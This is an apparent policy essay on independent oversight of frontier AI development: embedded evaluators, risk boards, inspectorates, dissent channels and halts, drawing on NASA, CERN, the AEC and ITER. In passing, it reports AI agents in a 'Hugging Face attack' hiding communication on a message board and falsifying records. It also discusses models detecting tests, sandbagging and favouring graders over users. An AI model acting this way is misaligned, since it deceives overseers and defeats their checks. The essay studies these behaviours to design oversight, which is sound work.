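A director who can choose and replace the evaluators can pick agreeable ones. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce, says that OpenAI must approve every employee Transluce sends to work inside the company. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some vetting makes sense when visitors will see valuable secrets, but it could also keep out a well-informed critic. In an international project, member governments could do the security checks while someone other than the director chose the evaluators.

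Payment creates a similar problem. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, its first "embedded" evaluator (one that works inside the company), and the two already run a joint business group. Accenture could therefore lose much more than an evaluation fee if it upset Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

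Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but a non-profit that refuses the companies' money needs other funding. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay for such groups. A single project has an advantage because its treaty could require members to fund an evaluator for several years at a time, from a budget the director does not control.

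An evaluator also needs computing power and full access to the model, including its weights, the versions saved during training, the training records and a copy without safety filters. OpenAI pays for the computing power that Transluce uses there and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If a treaty gave one project most of the advanced chips, an evaluator might have nowhere else to run its tests, so the treaty would have to reserve some machines for it.

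Published reports are less reassuring when the developer could have blocked them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written on behalf of METR, assessed part of Anthropic's August account of its own risks. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This counts in the review's favor, but outsiders cannot know how many other reviews, if any, a developer has vetoed.

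An AGI project might have good reasons not to publish everything, but it could still send complete findings to people its director does not control. Transluce will give its unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Similarly, a project could give its evaluators' reports to every member government.

Somebody must also be able to act on unfavorable test results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development.

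An evaluator may hold back even when its formal terms are good. METR and Redwood Research, whose staff reviewed the Hugging Face attack, said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, this concern shaped their judgements in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They had other developers to study. An evaluator whose only possible subject was a monopoly would have even more reason to be tactful, unless the treaty guaranteed its place.

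### A risk team and a board with a veto

Hastings-Woodhouse designed a system of checks for a project under the US government. It separates three jobs: technical teams argue that a model is safe, a risk monitoring team estimates how dangerous it is, and a board decides whether to go on. (A separate audit team would check that everyone followed the rules.)

The risk monitoring team would only estimate risk. At each stage of a model's development, it would estimate the probability of every serious outcome that the next step might cause, such as losing control of the model. It would also estimate the total risk of catastrophe and forecast the risk several steps ahead.

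The argument for a separate team goes back to a 1983 report on hazardous chemicals by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body. Risk assessment estimates how large a risk is, while risk management weighs it against the benefits of going ahead. Someone who does both may adjust the estimate to fit the decision they want. The temptation would be strong in an AGI project, because a high estimate could mean months of delay while a foreign competitor caught up.

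The technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They would do so at four kinds of checkpoint:

1. before pre-training, the main and most expensive stage of training
2. after pre-training, before the later training that adjusts the model's skills and behaviour
3. before the project uses the model internally, for example to speed up its own research
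4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

The burden of proof lies with the people who want to go ahead. If they cannot make a safety case, even if that is because nobody yet knows how, the project stops. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely.

The Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation, which shows that testing a model can itself be dangerous. A project would need to treat a hacking test as an expansion of the model's permissions and require a safety case for it.

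Between checkpoints, the technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list, and whenever they had increased "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) by a set factor. Under their own rules in 2025, OpenAI had to run new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic each time it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold. A 64-fold increase would trigger six rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

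Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run by contacting a duty officer. The officer would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk people out of stopping it. Increasingly senior people would have to approve keeping the run paused, and the board would have the final say.

The board would consist of technical experts under civilian leadership. Congress would give it the power to approve or refuse training at a new level of computing power and particular internal uses of a finished model. It would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as the contractors working there. Its authority would cover only technical safety, so it could stop a model but not decide how to negotiate with China afterwards.

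One model for this is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. It has up to five members, all experts in nuclear safety, with no more than three from one political party. The president appoints them and the Senate confirms their appointments. The Department of Energy has to give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse would make the AGI board's decisions binding.

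Passing a checkpoint would require a supermajority of the board. Suppose the board has five members, each with a 30% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe one. If their errors are independent, a board that decides by simple majority approves 16% of dangerous systems and rejects 6% of safe ones. If it needs a two-thirds majority, which means four of the five votes, it approves only 3% of dangerous systems but rejects 26% of safe ones.

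The real gain would be smaller because all five members would read the same safety case and risk estimate. There are also few people with the right expertise. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against choosing members by their general record in machine learning, since most of the 111 AI experts in one survey had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. The suggested recruits come from a few organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and the audit team would draw on a similar pool. Former colleagues could therefore end up in both groups and share the same blind spots.

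### Advice without a veto

The European laboratory in the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint would have a weaker check. Petropoulos and colleagues propose two expert boards outside the director's authority. A Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on developing and releasing more powerful systems, and a Mission Alignment Board would monitor whether the laboratory kept to its purpose. Both would give feedback publicly, but the member countries would keep ultimate control.

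An advisory board can still be effective if ignoring it is embarrassing. When it warns in public that a model is unsafe, ministers have to explain why they are going ahead. This pressure would probably work on the European laboratory, because it would operate fairly openly and face competition from other developers, but it would not work on MAGIC, whose secrecy would keep the warning from the public.

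But a binding veto lets a few unelected experts decide how much risk everyone else should accept, and governments may respond by appointing people who are unlikely to use it. As a compromise, the project could overrule its board only in writing, and would have to send its reasons and the board's objection to every member state before continuing work. This would suit reversible decisions better than the approval of a model that might escape.

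### What a tiny risk estimate is worth

A board with a veto still has to decide how far to trust the estimate it is given. CERN faced this problem before it switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. Some critics feared that its collisions could create microscopic black holes or strange forms of matter that would destroy the Earth.

CERN commissioned a safety study in 2003, mostly from physicists at other institutions. In 2008, it asked five particle physicists, most of whom worked at CERN, to update the study. They found no basis for concern. A panel that included a Nobel laureate then reviewed and endorsed their work. The panel came from CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a group of outside scientists that advises CERN's governing council.

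The outside panel made the process more independent, but everyone involved was a physicist, and CERN chose the reviewers of its own machine. Specialists from another field might have asked different questions, such as how often confident arguments in physics turn out to be wrong.

The main argument was that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, causing collisions at least as energetic as the collider's, without destroying it. But a black hole created by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one created in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Physicists therefore also pointed to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Astronomers can see that old ones have survived.

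Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used the collider as a test case in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, they point out, the figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may not fit the case, or somebody may have made a mistake in the calculation. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

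P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

The first term is the expert's estimate multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument fails, multiplied by the chance that it fails.

Suppose an expert estimates a risk at one in a billion, but the argument behind the estimate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in 10,000 if it were. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in ten million, about a hundred times the expert's estimate. Making the calculation more precise would hardly change the total, because nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

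These numbers show why a second, independent argument is so valuable. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The total risk in the example would then fall almost to the original one in a billion. If the flaws had a correlation of 0.5, the total risk would be about 50 times higher, because the arguments would often fail together, just as two similar teams miss the same errors. The example does not show that the collider was dangerous, since nobody knows the right values for the second term.

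The second term, the risk from the argument being unsound, is likely to be much larger for AI safety cases than for particle physics. The theory is less mature, and there is nothing like billions of years of cosmic rays to check it against. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is one in a million if a safety case is sound and 1% if it is not, and there is a 5% chance that it is unsound. The overall risk is then about one in 2,000. A risk monitoring team should therefore state how likely its argument is to be wrong, and the board should ask for a second argument that does not depend on the same tests.

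### NASA's technical authority after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. Engineers who worried about the damage had asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but the shuttle's managers did not obtain them. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, so the managers saw foam loss as a maintenance problem.

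NASA had a safety organisation at the time of the Columbia accident, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the organisation depended on the programmes it oversaw for its funding. The board also found that the managers responsible for the schedule and budget decided which technical rules they could waive. Safety specialists worked close to the programmes but did not have enough power to stop work.

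In August 2003, the board called for an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and alone could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide what counted as an abnormal event and separately check that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

NASA first gave this role to its chief engineer, who appointed specialists to make the technical decisions. By 2006, it had moved to a wider system in which engineering, safety and medical officers report separately from the programmes and can take a disagreement up to NASA's administrator.

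The new system faced an early test in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come off its tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely, though one safe flight does not prove that Griffin was right about the risk.

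Unlike the concerns of the engineers in 2003, the objection had reached the top of the agency and gone on the record. But it was still only advice to Griffin, who was also responsible for flying the shuttle on time. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, he would have had to persuade a technical board. If the director of an AGI project got the same kind of decision wrong, the project might have no fallback comparable to the space station.

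### Embedded evaluators in 2026

Outside groups were testing models ahead of release well before the Hugging Face attack. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI describes its work with outside groups, including the British and American AI institutes. It gave outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the release candidates.

The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, is part of the government, so it does not need the companies' money. But it is not a regulator, so it relies on companies to give it access and cannot forbid a release. It would be an obvious choice to evaluate an AGI project that included Britain, although the British government would then be helping to run both the project and one of the checks on it.

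Other outsiders already had access to more than finished products. Early in 2026, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which of its non-public information could appear in a public report.

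In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI published seven principles for independent evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that one of them gave developers time to fix a problem before evaluators published it.

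The two companies then disagreed with evaluators over control of the reports. Two people told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. More than 200 researchers had meanwhile signed a letter demanding that evaluators have control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

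On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

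METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish freely. Those in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether models scheme against their developers) and Goodfire (which studies models' inner workings). The table compares the terms published in the most detail.

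| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access close to an employee's | No prior approval; Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, and METR can say whether it agrees |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models and training data, and employees whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
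| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests | One report, with no results on models that only OpenAI uses |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. But OpenAI says the scope is narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

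Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise, and compares Goodfire's role to contract work. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

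If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it in another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours, but an employee with a serious worry may keep quiet because of them.

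In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, CNBC reported. Whoever is right, the dispute could make other employees reluctant to talk.

OpenAI's assessments had barely begun by December, so it is too early to judge them by their findings. Both companies' announcements focus on what evaluators may see and publish, and none of the terms described above lets an evaluator stop a model. Embedded evaluators have roughly the same access as Hastings-Woodhouse's board, but they have no vote.

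### Does separation leave evaluators ignorant?

Developers understand a model better than anyone else. They know which parts of the training went badly and which odd results they never followed up. A separate evaluator may spend weeks rediscovering things a developer could have explained in five minutes. For this reason, the National Research Council's 1983 report stopped short of recommending separate staff for assessing and managing risk.

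Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes of AGI justify a separate team anyway, and would keep it informed through regular meetings, perhaps weekly, with the safety and compliance teams. To be independent, evaluators need to be appointed and funded separately and reach their own verdicts, but they can have the same information as the developers. An evaluator could sit beside the developers and read all their messages while reporting to someone else.

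Evaluators can see some risks only from inside a company. Its monitoring software may miss some of the places where the company uses a model, or its staff may respond badly to alarms. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the model alone cannot reveal either problem. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also complained that none of OpenAI's assessors could read its internal messaging system.

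A different danger is that testers who share offices with developers for years may start to treat the developers' assumptions as common sense. Anthropic compares its arrangement with the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision. He found that its staff had often been too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

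Rotating the evaluators could reduce this, as could a waiting period before they take jobs with the developer. Both rules would be harder to apply in a single project than among rival companies. If the project employed most of the people who understood frontier models, its evaluators would mostly be former colleagues of the developers and would have few other places to work afterwards. They would also no longer see how different developers handle the same problem. The project could partly compensate by training new evaluators itself and having them spend time with each of its parallel teams.

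### Models that recognise a test

The other main objection is that even a fully independent evaluator learns little from a model that detects that it is being tested. Such a model might hide a dangerous ability by performing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only during the test.

Models can already recognise many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Today's models are probably better at this, but recognising a test when asked does not prove that a model will behave differently during one.

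Evaluators could miss misbehaviour if a model can recognise their tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, and evaluators give it 1,000 tests. If it cannot recognise the tests, the evaluators should see about ten failures, and the chance of seeing none is less than one in 20,000. If it recognises 90% of them and behaves perfectly in those, they should see about one failure, and the chance of seeing none is 37%. If it recognises 99%, that chance is about 90%.

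Evaluators can respond by examining work that the model did not treat as a test. In this example, 1,000 records of real tasks would still contain about ten failures. Apollo Research plans to check whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine their developers during internal use, whether training rewards such behaviour, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Most of this material is available only to an evaluator inside the company. The records also have to be accurate, and agents had falsified some of those from the Hugging Face attack.

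Goodfire's methods might reveal that a model has recognized a test even when this does not appear in its written reasoning. But the methods are still new, and a safety case that depended on them would have to allow for a large chance that they had missed something.

Unlike developers, separate evaluators can keep some tests secret from the people who train the model. If developers know every test, they may train the model until it passes, and it may learn to recognise the tests instead of becoming safer. Apollo Research reports that, in joint work with OpenAI, models could increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed. Evaluators could therefore share their general methods with developers but keep some tests secret, replacing each one once developers learn its contents.

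## An independent inspectorate inside the project

Before the attack on Hugging Face, one team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the hidden message board, but the leaders who handled an alert in July did not know this. To discover that the warning had got lost, someone would have had to examine the company rather than run more tests on the model. In a single project, an inspectorate would do this by finding out who received a warning, what the rules required them to do, and whether they did it.

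An inspectorate checks whether staff followed the safety rules, whether anyone suppressed a result, and whether people who disagree can object safely. Suppressed results can mislead even a good evaluator. If a dangerous model passes a test 30% of the time by luck, a team that runs the test up to five times and reports only a pass will have one to report 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). An evaluator who reads that report would conclude that the model is safe, but an inspector would find the missing runs by comparing the report with the computing records.

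Hastings-Woodhouse would also have the audit team look for weaknesses in how the whole project manages risk. The model for this is Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose job is to show how the company's own safety techniques and tests could fail. Few people have experience in both auditing and AI, so the team would probably need to hire some people from each field.

### The powers it needs

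An inspectorate that has to ask the director for documents will see only those the director wants it to see. An independent inspectorate needs at least five powers, and a project that opposed inspection could try to get around each of them.

| Power | What inspectors could do | How the project might frustrate them |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Visit laboratories, data centres and contractors without notice | Classify some work above the inspectors' security clearance |
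| Records | Copy test logs, messages and computing records | Keep the only copy where developers or models can alter it |
| Interviews | Question staff without a manager present | Choose the witnesses |
| Protected reports | Take complaints in confidence and reverse any retaliation | Work out who complained from details that few people knew |
| Stopping work | Freeze a training run or deployment during an inquiry | Make the freeze depend on the director's consent |

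Inspectors should probably have the power to stop work only when a rule has been broken, for example when a training run has begun without a safety case. If they could also stop a run because they found its safety case unconvincing, they would be doing the technical board's job.

American inspectors general already have some of these powers. Under a 1978 law, they can read their agency's records, subpoena information and investigate disclosures from staff, but they generally cannot stop the agency's work. If the AGI project were a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could oversee it and report to Congress twice a year. Those reports become public within 60 days, except for material that would endanger national security. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the Pentagon inspector general's office has enough technical expertise and suggests a special inspector general for AGI. The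 US has had special inspectors general for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue.

Legal powers are less effective if the person under inspection can dismiss the inspector. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. An international project could give its chief inspector a single fixed term and require a supermajority of member states to end it early.

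### From a complaint to a decision

Suppose a researcher discovers that her team ran a deception test five times, but that its safety case mentions only the one run the model passed. Her manager tells her that a software fault spoiled the other four, but she does not believe him.

Some organisations have a dissent channel that only passes a staff member's opinion to the leadership. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers a process that has to resolve the disagreement, modelled on the Differing Professional Opinions process that staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use to raise possible safety failures at power plants.

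The researcher would first find a surrogate to present her case, so she could stay anonymous. The inspectorate would copy the test logs the same day, before anybody could change them, and ask the technical board to postpone its vote on the model. A panel of three would then hear the complaint. Under the NRC's process, panel members should ideally understand the subject and come from outside the complainant's chain of command.

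The panel would question the manager, look for evidence of the software fault and have someone outside the team repeat the test. If the fault was real, the team would still have to add the four missing runs to its safety case and explain them. If there was no fault, the team would have to withdraw the safety case, and the inspectorate would open a separate inquiry into who left the results out. If the researcher thought the panel had not dealt with her concern, she could appeal, preferably to the technical board rather than the director.

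The surrogate, panel and appeal come from Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal. Copying the logs and postponing the vote are additions to it, because otherwise the evidence might disappear or the decision might come too late. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests that members of the audit team could sit on the panel. Those who do should not investigate the manager afterwards, or they would be judging their own case.

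A dissenter can get a full hearing and still lose. In 2013, Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that important equipment could survive an earthquake on nearby faults. A panel disagreed, his appeal failed in 2014, and the plant kept running. The NRC published the file, so outsiders could at least judge its reasons.

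Anonymity is hard to keep. If only five people knew about the missing test runs, the manager can guess who complained. MAGIC's separate compartments would make guessing even easier. Inspectors could disguise the source by requesting several teams' logs at once, as if for a routine check.

Fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing dissent channels, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. If each of the five people who knew about the missing runs had a 10% chance of reporting them, the chance that at least one would do so is 41%. If better protection raised each person's chance to 25%, the chance of at least one report would rise to 76%. Both results assume that the five decide independently, so they are probably too high for a team whose members all fear the same manager.

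The law might not protect the researcher much. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases, has said that nobody has tested whether statutory protections cover dissent channels. The law protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but four failed tests of an unreleased model might not meet that standard. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The proposal would also protect people who turn out to be wrong, which is acceptable when the disclosure goes to an inspector with a security clearance.

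At a private company, the researcher could resign and join a competitor. Under a worldwide monopoly she would have no competitor to join, and MAGIC could send her to prison for talking to a journalist. Its complaints process therefore has to be much better than a private company's would need to be.

### A halt that anyone can start

A complaint like hers could take weeks. For emergencies, any technician can start a halt through the duty officer. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the technician would then have about an hour to send a written justification to the audit and risk monitoring teams. If the threat seemed credible, the case would reach the board and a senior government official within several more hours.

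Other industries have similar rules. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, and airlines train junior crew members to challenge their captains. Hastings-Woodhouse uses CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence, as a model for speed. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

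A spy or a disgruntled employee could use the same rule to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a halt, with a quick review by the safety teams, but that might be too slow if a model could escape control within minutes. Honest mistakes would waste little time. If each of 1,000 technicians wrongly halted a run once every ten years, the project would have about 100 false alarms a year. If each halt lasted an hour, they would take up just over 1% of the project's running time.

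The proposal is less clear about what happens when the board cannot agree. Senior people have to approve a longer pause, which suggests that a run restarts if they do not. But the technical team also has to present a safety case before training resumes, and Hastings-Woodhouse lists resumption among the decisions that might need a supermajority. A divided board would restart the run under the first rule but keep it stopped if resumption needed a supermajority. Once an alarm has reached the board, the run should stay stopped, because the person who raised it may be unable to prove a danger that nobody has had time to study.

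Inspectors would also need to check what the team did during the halt. Developers under pressure to restart may train away the behaviour that caused the alarm. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that such hasty fixes can teach a model to deceive people or cheat at its tasks.

### A board that proposes its own successors

In the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint for a European laboratory, the nearest equivalent to an inspector general is the Mission Alignment Board, which would carry out internal audits and publish parts of them without interference from management. Member states would choose the board's first members. After that, members would leave at different times and propose their own successors, subject to the member states' approval.

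Letting the board propose its own successors makes it hard for a director or a newly elected government to fill it with allies, and it preserves experience. But people tend to choose successors who think as they do, so a blind spot among the first members could last for decades. The board could correct for this by reserving some seats for people it did not propose, such as nominees of national science academies.

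The audits would cover strategic matters but not day-to-day work. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that public bodies often account for every small expense while nobody examines why a large programme began, and they blame added bureaucracy for a decline in DARPA's performance. This is a fair warning, but the missing test runs were a day-to-day matter, so an auditor who looked only at strategy would not have found them.

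The board's other duties could compromise its audits. It would advise on which research programmes to start, and might then have to report that one of them was a mistake. The Scaling and Deployment Board would have a similar problem, because it would help write the laboratory's safety framework, share responsibility for applying it, and audit how well it worked.

The Responsible Governance Plan is a more promising idea. It would list in advance the developments that should trigger stronger oversight. For example, the laboratory might have to tighten security once its models reached a certain level of ability. An AGI project could use such a plan to enlarge its inspectorate automatically as its models improved. However, one part of the blueprint requires both the executive director and the member states to approve the plan, so a director could block stricter supervision.

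### The agency that promoted and regulated nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the best-known case of an organisation that had to both promote and regulate the same activity. In 1954, Congress told it to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to keep that industry safe.

The two duties came into conflict within two years. In 1956, a group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor between Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's committee of safety experts advised that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC approved construction anyway and refused to publish the advice. After the dispute became public, Congress gave the committee permanent legal status and required the AEC to publish the committee's reports. Part of Fermi 1's core melted in 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of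 coolant, although very little radiation escaped.

In 1961, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) put its regulatory staff under a separate director, but he and the official in charge of promoting reactors both reported to the same five commissioners. At hearings on emergency cooling systems that began in 1972, experts from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety rules, and some complained that the agency discouraged open discussion. In 1974, Congress abandoned internal separation and split the AEC in two, giving regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to another agency.

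An inspectorate that reported to the director of an AGI project would be in much the same position as the AEC's regulatory staff after 1961. It would have its own offices and chief, but the director, who wanted the next model, would still make the final decisions.

The 1974 reform also left the government's nuclear weapons plants largely to regulate themselves, and a secret state project to build AGI would be more like those plants than like a commercial power station. In 1989, FBI agents who suspected environmental crimes raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for warheads. The company that ran it later pleaded guilty and paid an $18.5 million fine. The raid required a police force from outside the nuclear programme, but an international organisation can usually keep the police out.

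### ITER and the French regulator

ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, accepted outside inspection from the start. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. It has many of the usual privileges of an international organisation, but its founding agreement requires it to obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and health and safety at work.

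In January 2022, the French nuclear regulator, then called ASN, refused to let ITER pass a "hold point" in the assembly of the reactor. The next step, welding together the sections of its huge steel vacuum vessel, would have been very difficult to undo. ASN wanted better evidence about the radiation shielding, the weight the building could bear, and the welding of slightly misshapen sections.

Later that year, ITER announced that the vessel sections needed repairs and that its own tests had found cracks in the cooling pipes of another component. It had to remove a section it had already installed. The cracked pipes were not among ASN's objections, so the outside regulator and the project's own engineers had each found problems. In 2024, ITER put off the start of its research until 2034, and ASN's decision was only one of several reasons for the delay.

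The members had spent billions, and ITER has no competitor on the same scale to expose its mistakes. ASN could still stop ITER, because ASN's authority and budget did not come from the project. It also had long experience of inspecting France's nuclear power stations. If one project were the only developer of frontier AI, the host country's regulator would have no comparable organisation to learn from and no settled engineering standards to apply.

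Members might also suspect the host of using safety as a bargaining tool. Under Intelsat for AGI, half the data centres would be in the United States, so an American regulator could stop much of the work. The other members would probably accept that power only if their own inspectors could check the regulator's reasons for using it.

### Immunity from national courts

States usually grant international organisations immunity from national courts so that no one government can control them through its judges. National labour law generally does not apply to their staff either. If an AGI project had immunity without a clause like ITER's, the researcher in the example could lose her job and have no ordinary court to turn to.

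A CERN employee who wants to challenge a decision appeals first to an internal board, which advises the Director-General, who then decides. An employee who loses normally has 90 days to take the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, an independent court in Geneva that serves dozens of international bodies. The tribunal can cancel the decision and award compensation, and its judgments are final.

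The tribunal can remedy an unfair dismissal, but it rules on the employee's rights, not on whether a machine is safe. A case can easily take more than a year, and by the time the tribunal ruled, an AGI project might have deployed the model the employee had complained about.

Contractors may have less protection. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), two men placed at the European Space Agency by outside firms complained that German courts had refused to hear their claims against the agency because of its immunity. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the refusal, partly because the men had other ways to seek compensation, including from the firms that had hired them out. Under Intelsat for AGI, people employed by a contractor such as Anthropic could presumably still sue their employer, while the staff of MAGIC's single facility would depend entirely on whatever tribunal the treaty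 provided.

Immunity could help an inspectorate by preventing a member state from using its courts to discover an inspector's sources. A treaty could therefore keep general immunity but remove it for serious safety violations and for retaliation against staff. The director should not decide when to waive it.

Petropoulos and colleagues would avoid much of the problem by making their laboratory a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private body under European Union law. They favour this form mainly because it is quick to set up, can take private money and can pay competitive salaries. A new treaty organisation like CERN would take years to establish, whereas EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, was operating ten months after its proposal. A Joint Undertaking is also subject to outside checks, since the European Court of Auditors examines such bodies and their staff can take employment disputes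 to the EU's courts.

### What companies have to do now

Private developers face a mixture of promises and law. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and audits, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It has four layers:

- controls on models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
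- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the findings and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems

The internal team is the closest thing to an inspectorate. But the accord is voluntary, and President Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also sets no common testing method and has no government-appointed auditor. None of the four layers gives an employee the right to stop work.

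Illinois has gone further with a law signed in July 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and that payment cannot depend on the result. The audit covers the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially followed its published safety framework.

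The developers must also let staff report concerns anonymously, update them monthly on their reports, and brief directors every quarter, excluding any director implicated in a report. An AGI project could copy this rule almost word for word.

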